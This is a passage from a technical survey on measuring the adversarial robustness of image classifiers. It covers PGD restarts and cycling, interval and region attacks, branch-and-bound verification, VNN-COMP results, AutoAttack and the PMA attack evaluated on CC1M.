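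The observed cycles lay on the boundary of the ball, and many alternated between two points. This can happen when most coordinates are at their limits and a few keep stepping back and forth across a peak. Stopping at the first repeat saved about 90% or more of the steps on eight networks, 42% to 46% on two and less than 2% on the other two. Successful runs were much shorter, with a median of two or three steps on every network.

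More steps would therefore not have helped on most of the images where PGD failed. Even on the two networks where runs rarely repeated, doubling the limit from 500 to 1,000 steps lowered robust accuracy by less than 0.1 points. Restarting from a new random point after each cycle lowered it by at most 0.34 points on the seven CIFAR networks tested.

A smaller step size breaks a cycle, but the run then finds an error only if there is one near the peak. In the example above, smaller steps only bring the run closer to the harmless peak at −0.1. When PGD cycles on an image, Doldo and colleagues describe the image as robust, but they didn't check these images with a complete verifier. The run in our example cycles even though there is an error at 0.2, so a cycle proves that one run will fail but doesn't prove that the input is robust.

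### Losing an error that the run had found

Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks) returned the last point of a run even when only an earlier point was an error. In the original attack on k-winners-take-all, this happened for 23% of the images.

Saving the best point of the run, rather than only the last, fixes this and takes almost no extra computation. Adding steps can make the problem worse, since the run has more chances to leave the region of errors. On a smooth two-class problem, the loss usually keeps rising after the first error, so the last point is an error too. The problem is worse on jagged or randomized networks, and perhaps also when the nearest error is almost as far away as the budget allows, because the region of errors inside the ball may then be small.

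### Can the path of a run reveal a miss?

In a small Fashion-MNIST study by a single independent author, Durgule, the loss curves were similar on two adversarially trained networks, with average losses of 0.388 and 0.440 after 20 steps. These curves don't show whether the path of an attack run can reveal that the run missed an adversarial example.

These curves come from attacks with a budget of 0.1, where the two networks had similar robust accuracies of 73.0% and 75.3%. Their accuracies differ greatly only at a budget of 0.2, where they are 8.4% and 68.2%. We would therefore expect similar loss curves at 0.1.

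The study's figures show a clear difference in gradient patterns between the two networks, although its abstract also describes the patterns as similar. The study measures how well successive gradients align, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated directions. At the first step, the average was 0.758 on the network trained for a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 on the one trained for 0.2. The network with less stable gradients was more robust at the larger budget. The study used one small architecture, one dataset and no exact solver, so it can't show whether misses can be recognized from the gradients. That would require separate curves for missed inputs and for inputs that a verifier has proved robust.

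## What further starts recover

A new starting point can help an attack avoid a flat region or a local maximum of the loss that isn't adversarial. For one input, the benefit of restarts depends on p, the chance that a random start succeeds. Across a test set, it depends on how p varies between inputs, which one run per input can't measure.

### Many starts on one input

Suppose an attack runs from k starting points, each an independent random draw from the allowed ball. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is

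1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula applies only to random starts, since runs from the original input are all the same.

For a 95% chance of success, (1 − p)^k must be at most 0.05. When p is small, this takes about 3/p starts. In the earlier example with rival classes A and B and a budget of 0.3, p was smaller when the nearest error was almost at the budget. The numbers of starts needed for a 95% chance, when the attack minimizes the margin, are:

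| | δ̂ = 0.10 | δ̂ = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate | 6 | 21 |
| Five coordinates, all needed | 195 | about 71,000 |
| Five coordinates, one enough | 2 | 5 |

Restarting takes little compute when an input has several separate weaknesses, but it quickly becomes impractical when many coordinates all have to start on the right side.

### One start on many inputs

Let pᵢ be the success probability of vulnerable input i. After k starts on each input, the expected share of vulnerable inputs that the attack has found is

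average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

With one start, this is just the average of p, so one start finds 50% whether every input has p = 0.5 or half have p = 1 and half have p = 0. Ten starts find 99.9% in the first case but still only 50% in the second. The table adds two other sets of inputs with the same average:

| Success probabilities | 1 start | 2 starts | 10 starts | 100 starts | 1,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
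| All 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 99.9% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| Half 0.999, half 0.001 | 50% | 50.1% | 50.5% | 55% | 82% |
| Half 1, half 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first and last rows are the extremes. If one start finds a share s of the vulnerable inputs, k starts will find at least s and at most 1 − (1 − s)^k, apart from sampling error. For example, on the network that Tjeng and colleagues trained for a budget of 0.4, PGD found 57% of the vulnerable inputs. If it used one random start per input, ten starts would have found between 57% and 99.98%.

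A second start on every input narrows the range. It adds the average of p(1 − p), which is 25 percentage points in the first row and nothing in the last. The kth start adds the average of p(1 − p)^(k−1).

An evaluator can estimate this last quantity by running all k starts on every input, including those already broken by an earlier start, and counting the inputs on which exactly one start succeeded. An input with success probability p is counted with probability k · p(1 − p)^(k−1), so dividing the count by k estimates how many inputs the last start added. If 30 inputs each had exactly one success in ten starts, the tenth start added about three inputs, and an eleventh should add no more than that on average. The estimate covers only the next start, and thousands of further starts could still break many more inputs or none.

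### What 100,000 failures prove

If p, the chance that an attack succeeds from a random start, were 3 in 100,000, then 100,000 random starts would all fail about 5% of the time. So after 100,000 failures, we can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3 in 100,000. The input could still have an adversarial example, because if p were one in a million, all 100,000 starts would fail about 90% of the time.

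Such small values of p can occur in ordinary loss landscapes. If ten coordinates all had to start on the right side for the example with δ̂ = 0.28, p would be about 2 in a billion, and the chance that any of 100,000 starts succeeded would be about 0.02%.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and continued each run until the loss levelled off. They used both normally and adversarially trained networks. For each image and network, the final losses formed a tight cluster with no outliers.

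The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball would be, and the loss dipped along the straight line from one to another. PGD had therefore reached many separate local maxima with similar loss.

From this, Mądry and colleagues inferred that PGD is close to the best possible first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjectured that no such attack would find significantly higher maxima. In further support, they found that networks trained to resist PGD also resisted a wide range of other attacks. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with much higher loss might exist, but argued that these would be hard to find with first-order methods.

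The experiment is good evidence about where PGD usually ends up, at least on these five images, but weaker evidence about whether the classifier errs somewhere in the ball. With ten classes, a cross-entropy loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) guarantees a correct answer, and a loss above ln 10 (about 2.30) guarantees an error. Between these values the classifier may be right or wrong, so even a tight cluster of losses can include both correct answers and errors. And 100,000 runs would probably miss any maximum whose basin covers much less than 1/100,000 of the ball.

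### Starts moved by interval bounds

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019) challenged this inference in *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals*, using an attack that moves each starting point before running PGD. An ordinary gradient gives the slope at a single point, which can lead towards a small local peak. Their interval attack instead uses the slope of bounds that hold throughout a small box around the current point.

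The bounds come from symbolic interval analysis, a method developed for verification. For each neuron, it computes two parallel linear functions that the neuron's output must lie between. If the output for x between 0 and 1 lies between 2x and 2x + 3, for example, the interval gradient is 2, however much the output varies within those limits. The attack then works like this:

1. Take a small box around the current point and check whether the bounds rule out an error inside it.
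2. If they do, enlarge the box until they no longer do, or until its radius reaches half the perturbation budget.
3. Take a step along the interval gradient for this box and return the result to the allowed ball.
4. If the classifier errs, stop. Otherwise, return to step 1, and after a fixed number of rounds run PGD from the point reached.

The bounds over a large box are loose and can give the wrong direction, while those over a tiny box add little information to the ordinary gradient.

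Wang and colleagues picked two images on which PGD had failed and the interval attack had succeeded. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' test on them, with 100,000 random starts per image. PGD found no errors on either image, and its final losses clustered between 0 and 1. When the interval attack first moved the starts, it found more than 50,000 errors, many of them with a much higher loss.

On these images, p was probably below 3 in 100,000 for PGD but above one half for the interval attack. No one could have told from the tight cluster of losses that much higher losses were reachable. Wang and colleagues chose the images for this difference, so the experiment proves that such inputs exist but can't show how common they are.

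It is less clear whether the result refutes the conjecture about first-order attacks. Wang and colleagues call their attack first-order, but it uses bounds computed from the network's weights, and Mądry and colleagues limited their conjecture to attacks that use only gradients of the loss. Either way, 100,000 failed PGD runs do not establish that an input is robust.

### How often do better starts help?

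Wang and colleagues also compared the attacks on 1,024 randomly selected MNIST test images, using three networks that had been through PGD adversarial training at a budget of 0.3. The success rates were:

| Network | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | Interval attack | Relative gain over PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 512 units | 39.2% | 42.2% | 56.2% | 43% |
| Five hidden layers of 2,048 units | 34.4% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 29% |
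| Convolutional network released by Mądry and colleagues | 7.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 61% |

Wang and colleagues report a 38% gain over PGD for the second network, but the increase from 34.4% to 44.4% is a gain of 29%. The 38% figure is the gain over the Carlini-Wagner attack. Correcting this lowers their average gain over PGD from 47% to about 45%.

These results are good evidence that PGD missed many errors on all three networks, but weaker evidence that ordinary restarts would have missed them too. On the first two networks, each attack had the same amount of time, enough for about 7,200 PGD steps on one and 42,000 on the other. At 40 steps per run, the length Wang and colleagues give for PGD, that would be about 180 and 1,050 starts. But they don't say whether they divided the steps this way or used much longer runs.

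On the convolutional network, restarts might have closed part of the gap. In 40-step tests by Mądry and colleagues, the error rate of their MNIST network was 6.8% with one start and 9.6% with twenty. Wang and colleagues measured 7.2% for PGD, which is close to the single-start figure. If the two tests are comparable, twenty ordinary starts would have found about half of the extra errors the interval attack found. The comparison is rough because one test used only 1,024 images and the networks may not have been identical.

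### When a wider search changes the verdict

Logit pairing looked like a strong defence until researchers attacked it with more starts and other settings. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, trained networks to give similar logits (the scores computed before the softmax) to both images in a pair. Adversarial logit pairing pairs an image with its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing uses two unmodified images, so training doesn't require an attack and takes less computation.

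Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised ImageNet accuracy under PGD attacks from 1.5% to 27.9%. They also found that clean logit pairing was competitive with adversarial training on two datasets.

By contrast, Mosbach and colleagues (2018) found in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the two methods that need less computation, clean logit pairing and logit squeezing (which penalizes large logits), provided no actual robustness. They distorted the loss surface, making adversarial examples hard to find with gradients. Adversarial logit pairing did not greatly improve on adversarial training alone.

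They recommend many random restarts together with an exhaustive search over PGD's settings. Restarts take more samples from the ball but leave the basin unchanged, while a different step size or number of steps can enlarge the basin. If p is 0.001 with the default settings, 100 starts have about a 10% chance of producing at least one success. If better settings raise p to 0.1, at least one of the 100 starts will almost certainly succeed. Because they recommend both together, restarts alone can't be credited with the changed verdict on logit pairing.

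### Choosing starts by their scores

Random starts can lie far apart in the ball and still give almost the same class scores. For the earlier linear classifier with 784 equal weights, moving every pixel by ε in the best direction changes the margin about 48 times as much as a random start typically does. If the scores hardly differ between starts, the same wrong class will usually be closest each time, and an attack on the margin will begin by moving towards that class. This fits what Carlini and colleagues found: random steps did not help much, but a small step towards the nearest adversarial example did.

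Output-diversified initialization instead chooses starting points that differ in their class scores. Before each run, the attack draws a random weight between −1 and 1 for every class. It then takes a few gradient steps to raise the weighted sum of the class scores and starts the main attack from there. One set of weights may raise the score of one wrong class and lower another's, and the next set may do the opposite.

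The one-coordinate example with rivals A and B shows how diversified starts could help. All scores are linear, so their weighted sum either rises or falls steadily from left to right. Positive and negative weights are equally likely, so with enough steps, half of the starts reach the left edge and half reach the right edge. Diversified starts succeed with probability 50% for any δ̂ below the budget, because B scores higher than the true class at the right edge. Ordinary random starts succeed with probability 43% at δ̂ = 0.10 and 13% at δ̂ = 0.28.

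The benefit in this example is greatest near the budget. At δ̂ = 0.28, ten starts succeed with probability 99.9% instead of 76%. A real network's scores are nonlinear, so the initial steps may also get stuck, and nothing guarantees that half of the starts will reach an error.

Another option is one targeted run per wrong class. If the scores are linear and the runs are long enough, this finds an adversarial example for every vulnerable input. Any misses that remain after long runs must therefore come from curvature in the scores or from faults such as rounding.

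In the example with A and B at δ̂ = 0.28, two targeted runs always find the error, while two margin-minimizing runs from random starts have only a 25% chance of finding it. The number of targeted runs per image grows with the number of classes, from nine on CIFAR-10 to 999 on ImageNet. An evaluator with limited time can target only the highest-scoring wrong classes, but this may leave out the only one whose score can exceed the correct class's.

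Targeting doesn't replace random starts. In a two-class problem, for example, there is only one possible target, so targeting can't get an attack past a peak in the loss where the model still classifies the input correctly. An attack can also run several random starts for each target.

### How much restarts add in recent tests

On adversarially trained image classifiers, the gain from random restarts can be very small. When Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD after each cycle, robust accuracy fell by at most 0.34 percentage points, even on networks where the attack restarted many times. On four of their seven CIFAR networks, unsuccessful runs began to repeat after 35 to 44 steps on average, so the limit of 500 steps per image allowed roughly 11 to 14 runs.

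*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) compares vision transformers that use standard attention with ones that use differential attention, which subtracts one attention map from another. Its main results average the success rates of several PGD runs. When the researchers instead used three random starts per input, success rates rose on all four datasets.

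With restarts, the models with differential attention were still more vulnerable to small perturbations than the other kind. Restarts can therefore change the reported level of robustness without changing which model looks better.

Extra starts have a somewhat larger effect in attacks on systems that act in an environment. Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, studied neural networks that steer four simulated agents across a grid. Each agent sees only its immediate surroundings, and the attack slightly changes what it sees at every step to make it choose a different action. Ahmed ran ten-step PGD from five random starts and reported the lowest of the five success rates, measured as the share of agents that reach their goals. For the three networks tested, this rate was 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with one start.

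The five-start figure may understate how much restarts help the attack. If each of the five rates is an average over all 30 episodes, the lowest one reflects only the start that worked best for the attack overall. Taking the start that worked best in each episode could give a lower figure, which is also why evaluators of classifiers should combine runs input by input.

### Why a small gain can be misleading

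Restarts add most on inputs where p is neither very large nor very small. Going from one start to five raises the chance of success by (1 − p) − (1 − p)^5:

| Success probability p | Gain from four more starts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 53 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 |
| 0.0001 | 0.04 |

A small average gain therefore shows only that few inputs have intermediate values of p. The rest may be easy to break, almost impossible to break from a random start, or truly robust.

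Suppose a test set of 500 images contains 100 vulnerable ones, and a single start succeeds with probability 0.99 on 70 of them, 0.3 on 5 and 0.0001 on 25. One start finds about 71 of the vulnerable images, five find 74, and twenty find 75. Going from five starts to twenty lowers the measured robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points, and even 100 starts find hardly any more. The attack still misses 25 vulnerable images, so the reported robust accuracy is 5 points too high, but an evaluator who saw the count level off might reasonably conclude that the attack had found nearly everything. Each missed image would need about 30,000 starts for a 95% chance of success. Researchers have also built networks with planted adversarial examples that attacks miss even with 1,000 restarts.

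Ahmed's results show that a success rate can stay stable as restarts are added and still be far from what another attack achieves. At a budget of 0.20, the network with ordinary training still brought 72.5% of agents to their goals under PGD with five starts. A single full-size gradient step from the original observation, within the same budget, cut this to 2.5%. That 70-point gap is much larger than the few points that restarts added. Part of it may not come from errors that PGD missed, because the attacks try to change an agent's next action and some changed actions do more harm than others.

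Too few steps can also keep p close to zero at almost every starting point. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn images into features for other models to use. They added a simple classifier to each encoder and attacked it with PGD, mostly under a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. They ran the attack ten times per image, using five starts for each of two step sizes. They counted an image as surviving if the true class still scored higher than the wrong class that had been closest before the attack.

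For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, 60.1% of the correctly classified images survived ten runs of 10 steps, but only 8.4% survived ten runs of 200 steps. All ten short runs therefore missed an adversarial example for more than half of these images. Survival fell by at least 20 percentage points on 17 of the 42 encoders. The effect was smaller under an ℓ∞ limit, where going from 10 to 100 steps lowered survival by up to 27.7 points.

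Comparing one start with five would have given little warning of this. Huang and colleagues measured how much further ten-step PGD lowered the margin than a single gradient step did for each encoder. On a subset of 20 encoders, the ranking by this measure was almost the same with one start as with five (rank correlation above 0.97). Such agreement could persuade an evaluator to stop adding starts, even though a stable ranking doesn't mean that the success rates were stable.

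The encoders with large drops in survival had no adversarial training. Huang and colleagues compared four robust encoders with standard versions of the same architectures, and found that increasing the attack from 10 to 200 steps at the main budget did not reduce the robust encoders' survival. Longer runs therefore matter far more on some networks than on others, and the number of starts needed depends on how long each run is.

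## Stronger searches, from exact solvers to attacks on large networks

Extra starts help a gradient attack only if at least one lands in the basin of an adversarial example. Other searches divide the allowed ball into pieces, or solve small exact problems in different parts of the input space. They can find errors without following a downhill path from the starting point, including errors that a gradient run moves away from. These methods work best on small networks. On large image classifiers, researchers mostly combine several attacks and usually don't know δ̂.

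### Branch and bound on ReLU states

Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the margin over any one rival class is linear and its minimum is easy to find. Branch and bound fixes the ReLUs one at a time:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin for all inputs in the current case. The first case is the whole allowed ball.
2. If the bound is above zero, discard the case, because it contains no error.
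3. If no ReLU in the case can still switch, find the lowest margin exactly. If it is negative, stop, because the search has found an adversarial example.
4. Otherwise, pick a ReLU that can still switch, split the case into one where it is on and one where it is off, and return to step 1 for each.

An earlier example had a single coordinate s between −0.3 and 0.3 and the margin

m(s) = −s + 2 · max(0, s + 0.1) − 4 · max(0, s − 0.1)

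A gradient attack from the original input, s = 0, moved left and got stuck near −0.1, although there are errors to the right of 0.2. Branch and bound finds one even with crude bounds that simply add up the smallest possible value of each term:

| Case | Range of s | Lower bound on the margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | −0.3 to 0.3 | −1.1 | split on the second ReLU |
| Second ReLU off | −0.3 to 0.1 | −0.1 | split on the first ReLU |
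| Both off | −0.3 to −0.1 | 0.1 | discard |
| First on, second off | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.1 | discard |
| Both on | 0.1 to 0.3 | −0.3, reached at s = 0.3 | error found |

The gradient attack would have had to pass through s = 0.1, where the margin is 0.3, higher than at the start. Branch and bound treats the two sides of this peak as separate problems. With a budget of 0.19, the lowest margin in the last case would be 0.03, and the same steps would prove the input robust.

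If n ReLUs can switch, there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or more than a million for n = 20. Branch and bound therefore relies on tight bounds, as did the mixed-integer solver that Tjeng and colleagues used, but newer tools compute these bounds faster.

Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the best tools increasingly use branch and bound with linear bounds computed on graphics processors. The winner, α,β-CROWN, bounds the network's outputs between linear functions and uses gradient ascent to tighten these bounds. A poor local maximum does less harm here than in an attack because the bound is still valid, although it is looser and the tool may have to split more cases.

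### Branch and bound as an attack

A verifier must rule out every case to prove that an input is robust. An attack needs only one adversarial example, so it can start with the cases that have the lowest bounds and abandon unpromising ones without ruling them out. This saves time, but a failed search doesn't prove that the input is robust. BaB-Attack, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns branch and bound on ReLU states into an attack.

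Such a search makes most sense for inputs that faster attacks have failed to break. At 100 seconds per image, 10,000 images would take more than 11 days on one machine. Several verifiers in the competition try a quick search for errors before they attempt a proof. The competition's totals combine the errors found by this first search with those that branch and bound found later, so it's unclear from them how much branch and bound adds.

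### Searching one linear region at a time

Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, don't try to cover the whole ball. They search a random selection of linear regions, where each region is the set of inputs that share the same on/off pattern. Within a region, finding the nearest error for a chosen wrong class is a linear program for ℓ∞ distance and a convex quadratic program for Euclidean distance, which they used in their tests. A solver can find the exact optimum of either. The search works as follows:

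1. Run DeepFool to get a first adversarial example, and move it back towards the original input as far as the decision boundary.
2. Find the nearest error in the region that contains the original input.
3. Draw random points around several of the closest adversarial examples so far, and find the nearest error in each point's region.
4. Do the same around the single closest example.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with points drawn from a smaller neighbourhood.

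The examples in step 3 can be up to 1.5 times as far away as the best one, which helps the search avoid settling too early on one part of the input space. With the paper's settings, the search checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

Searching a random point's region finds an error if the region contains one, even if a gradient run from that point would end elsewhere. In the earlier example with rival classes A and B, all scores were linear, so the whole ball is a single region. A region search that considers both classes finds B's error from any point, while an attack that minimized the margin succeeded from only 13% of starts at δ̂ = 0.28. Region search has less of an advantage when the errors lie in only one of several regions. In the branch-and-bound example, where the margin peaks at s = 0.1, the random point still has to land to the right of the peak, and it is no more likely to do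 so than a random start for PGD.

Croce and Hein compared the region search with an exact solver on 50 MNIST images and two networks, with 50 and 65 hidden units. The region search found the exact minimal distance for every image on both networks. The Carlini-Wagner attack's distances were on average 2.7% too large on one network and 6.9% on the other, but the worst was 45% too large on each. The region search took at most about two seconds per image, while their own version of the exact solver took more than 1,000.

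They then tested 18 larger networks with up to 10,240 hidden units. On 16 of them, the Carlini-Wagner attack's distances were on average 1.3% to 9.0% larger than the region search's. However, the region search did much worse on some images. In the most extreme case, the Carlini-Wagner attack found an error at about a quarter of the region search's distance.

Running the region search for longer helped only partly. On one network, Croce and Hein picked the 79 images for which the Carlini-Wagner attack had found an adversarial example at least 5% closer than theirs, and applied their method seven times in a row. Their method then had the closer example for 24 of the 79. A later version, with Jonas Rauber as co-author, extends the method to larger networks.

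### Why exact search can take so long

For ReLU networks, deciding whether the allowed ball contains an error is NP-complete. Given an on/off pattern for the ReLUs, a linear program can quickly check whether that pattern allows an error, but no known algorithm quickly finds such a pattern for every network. Katz and colleagues proved the hardness result in the paper that introduced Reluplex, the verifier that Carlini and colleagues used to measure distance gaps.

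The proof idea is that a small ReLU network can represent a logical formula. Suppose that each input lies between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", one ReLU computes

max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃)

This is 1 when the clause is false and 0 when it is true. To exclude values between 0 and 1, the network can also compute, for every input x,

max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 1)

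This is zero at x = 0 and x = 1 and positive in between. If all of these terms can be zero at once, some choice of true and false values satisfies the whole formula. A fast method for checking any ReLU network would therefore also work for any such formula, and no one has found a fast method for that in decades of trying.

The 2025 competition included 100 networks that encode formulas of up to 100 variables in a similar way. Three of the seven tools gave the right answer for all 100. Half of the formulas had a solution, and SobolBox, which samples inputs and improves the best ones but doesn't produce sound proofs, found one for only 10 of those 50. NP-completeness describes the worst case, so it doesn't determine how long a solver needs for a particular network and input.

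### What verifiers can settle now

The results in Kaulen and colleagues show how much the difficulty varies between networks. The table gives the share of cases that α,β-CROWN left undecided:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Input coordinates | Cases | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 0% |
| cGAN, image generation | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 0% |
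| CORA, small images | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 15% |
| CIFAR-100, small colour photographs | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 35.5% |

The time limit was 116 seconds per case for ACAS Xu and 100 seconds for CIFAR-100, and the CORA benchmark's limit is deliberately short. The number of parameters alone doesn't determine the difficulty. ACAS Xu networks have only five input coordinates, so a verifier can divide up the input space directly instead of splitting on ReLUs.

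On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 100 of 200 cases robust, found adversarial examples for 29, and left 71 undecided. The undecided share would be lower on ordinary test images, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed this benchmark, had removed images that a fast incomplete verifier could prove robust. The team had kept some images with known adversarial examples, about 18% of the cases. That would be around 36 of the 200, so α,β-CROWN may have failed to find adversarial examples for a few inputs known to be vulnerable.

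Another tool, NNV, reported proofs for 190 of the same 200 cases. At least 19 of these must be cases where α,β-CROWN reported an adversarial example. One of NNV's methods gives only probabilistic guarantees, so its 95% figure can't be compared with the others.

In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a competition that had grown to 3,618 cases. α,β-CROWN won again. The CIFAR-100 benchmark still had 200 cases, each with a time limit of about 100 seconds. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, had only 18 cases, with an average limit of 20 minutes.

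Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed one of the new benchmarks, had first run α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds per image on six networks with special training to make proofs easier. The last column adds the undecided share to the share proved robust, to give the range in which the true robust accuracy must lie:

| Dataset and budget | Network | Proved robust | Undecided | True robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
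| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0% to 72.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3% to 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 35.5% | 1.3% | 35.5% to 36.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 34.6% | 1.3% | 34.6% to 35.9% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 27.8% | 2.4% | 27.8% to 30.2% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 28.4% | 4.0% | 28.4% to 32.4% |

The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 cases, or 5%. Those cases used about 35 days of computing time. They make it impossible to say which of the two networks is more robust at a budget of 2/255.

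Rounding also limits exactness. In 2025, the organizers found adversarial examples that fooled a network on one type of hardware but not on another. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues therefore checked all reported examples with a fixed version of the software and created a separate category for those that met the output condition only within a tolerance of 0.0001. Rounding can affect whether an input is vulnerable only if its lowest margin in the ball is almost zero, which typically happens when δ̂ is almost equal to the budget.

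### AutoAttack and the failures it covers

For most large image classifiers, no verifier can compute δ̂ in a reasonable time, so researchers use the best attack result instead. The usual reference is AutoAttack. Its standard version has four parts:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a ratio loss, run separately against nine target classes.
- FAB, the minimal-norm attack.
- Square Attack, which makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help. It doesn't use gradients.

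AutoAttack counts an input as broken if any of its component attacks succeeds. The targeted runs help when the cross-entropy run moves toward the wrong target class, the ratio loss helps when the softmax is saturated, and Square Attack can still make progress where the gradient is zero or jagged.

Combining attacks helps more when they fail on different inputs. Suppose each of four attacks misses 10% of the vulnerable inputs. Together they miss only 0.01% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they all fail on the same inputs. All four would miss an error that every gradient attack reaches only from a tiny set of starting points and that random changes rarely find.

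### How much plain PGD misses on large networks

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, compared PGD, AutoAttack and other attacks on 29 leading adversarially trained networks. The budget was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. They also proposed a new loss, the probability margin:

L = p_max − p_y

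Here p_y is the probability of the true class and p_max the highest probability of any wrong class. The gradient of this loss combines two cross-entropy gradients:

∇L = p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_max · ∇(log p_max)

The first term lowers the probability of the true class without choosing a target, and the second raises the probability of the leading wrong class. As the two probabilities get closer, the attack focuses more on the leading wrong class.

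Their full attack, PMA, uses 100 steps. In the first 25, it only tries to lower p_y, and then it switches to the full loss. The step size starts at twice the budget in each stage and shrinks to zero, so early steps can jump across small obstacles. The next table shows how far the robust accuracy under each attack was above the AutoAttack figure, in percentage points and averaged over the networks:

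| Dataset | Networks | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, probability margin | PMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 4.3 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet | 11 | 3.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

With the same number of steps, changing only the loss removes about three quarters of the gap between the errors found by plain PGD and by AutoAttack on each dataset. On these networks, the loss seems to matter more than the starting point.

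PMA takes about 3% of AutoAttack's running time. With a fixed total of 100 steps, a single run found more adversarial examples than several shorter ones. On six networks, dividing the steps among five runs raised measured robust accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points.

A gap of three points in robust accuracy can mean that PGD missed more than a tenth of the vulnerable images. On one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 93.27% without any attack, 73.98% under PGD and 71.10% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 22.17 points and PGD by 2.88 points less, so PGD missed at least 13% of the vulnerable images. The same calculation gives minimum shares of 8% to 13% on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks, 10% to 17% on CIFAR-100, and 8% to 15% on ten of the eleven ImageNet networks. These shares resemble the 11% to 21% that Tjeng and colleagues found with exact solutions on three of their four small MNIST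 networks. The true shares on the large networks may be higher, because AutoAttack can miss errors too.

The two exceptions are models that mix several classifiers. PGD missed at least 25% of the vulnerable inputs on the CIFAR-10 model and 41% on the ImageNet model. Changing only the loss closed about 80% of the gap to AutoAttack on the first model and about 90% on the second, which again suggests that the problem is the loss rather than too few starting points.

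AutoAttack missed some errors. Xie and colleagues combined PMA with targeted APGD and measured robust accuracy 0.02 to 0.15 points lower than AutoAttack did on all 29 networks, in a quarter of the time. On the CIFAR-10 networks, they also combined 17 attacks, which gave a robust accuracy less than 0.2 points below AutoAttack's on nine networks but almost one point below it on the mixed classifier.

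The last few attacks added found almost no new errors, which suggests that more attacks of this kind would find few others. But all 17 attacks use gradients, so they may all miss the same errors.

### A million images and the link with δ̂

To test more images, Xie and colleagues built CC1M, a set of one million captioned images from web pages. They removed broken images, simple icons, and outliers, which they identified by measuring how far each image lies from the rest of the data. The images have no ImageNet labels, so the researchers measured relative robustness, the share of images for which an attack fails to change the network's own prediction.

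For the five leading ImageNet networks, relative robustness under PMA was above 59% on the ImageNet test set and below 19% on CC1M. The attack was the same and only the images changed, so this gap is not evidence that PMA missed errors on ImageNet. Many web images don't clearly belong to any ImageNet class, so a small change may alter the prediction.

On CC1M, relative robustness was 3.56 to 11.86 points higher under PGD with cross-entropy than under PMA. AutoAttack would have taken months on the full set, so Xie and colleagues ran it on a random sample of 10,000 images. Relative robustness under AutoAttack was at most 0.8 points lower than under PMA.

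These results also give indirect evidence about δ̂ on large networks. The share of vulnerable inputs that PGD missed, with AutoAttack as the reference, was smaller on CC1M for all five networks:

| Network | ImageNet | CC1M |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 11% | 5% |
| Mixed classifier | 41% | 15% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 9% | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-L, second training method | 10% | 6% |
| Swin-B | 14% | 7% |

If predictions on CC1M are easier to change, more of its vulnerable images should have a δ̂ well below the budget, where PGD rarely fails. The lower miss rates fit this explanation. This comparison keeps the network fixed, unlike the one between the networks of Tjeng and colleagues.

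The evidence is still weak, because Xie and colleagues didn't measure any distances and the web images may differ in other ways that help PGD. The two columns also aren't quite comparable, because the ImageNet figures leave out images that the network misclassified before any attack, while CC1M has no labels that would allow this.

### How an estimated δ̂ distorts the curve

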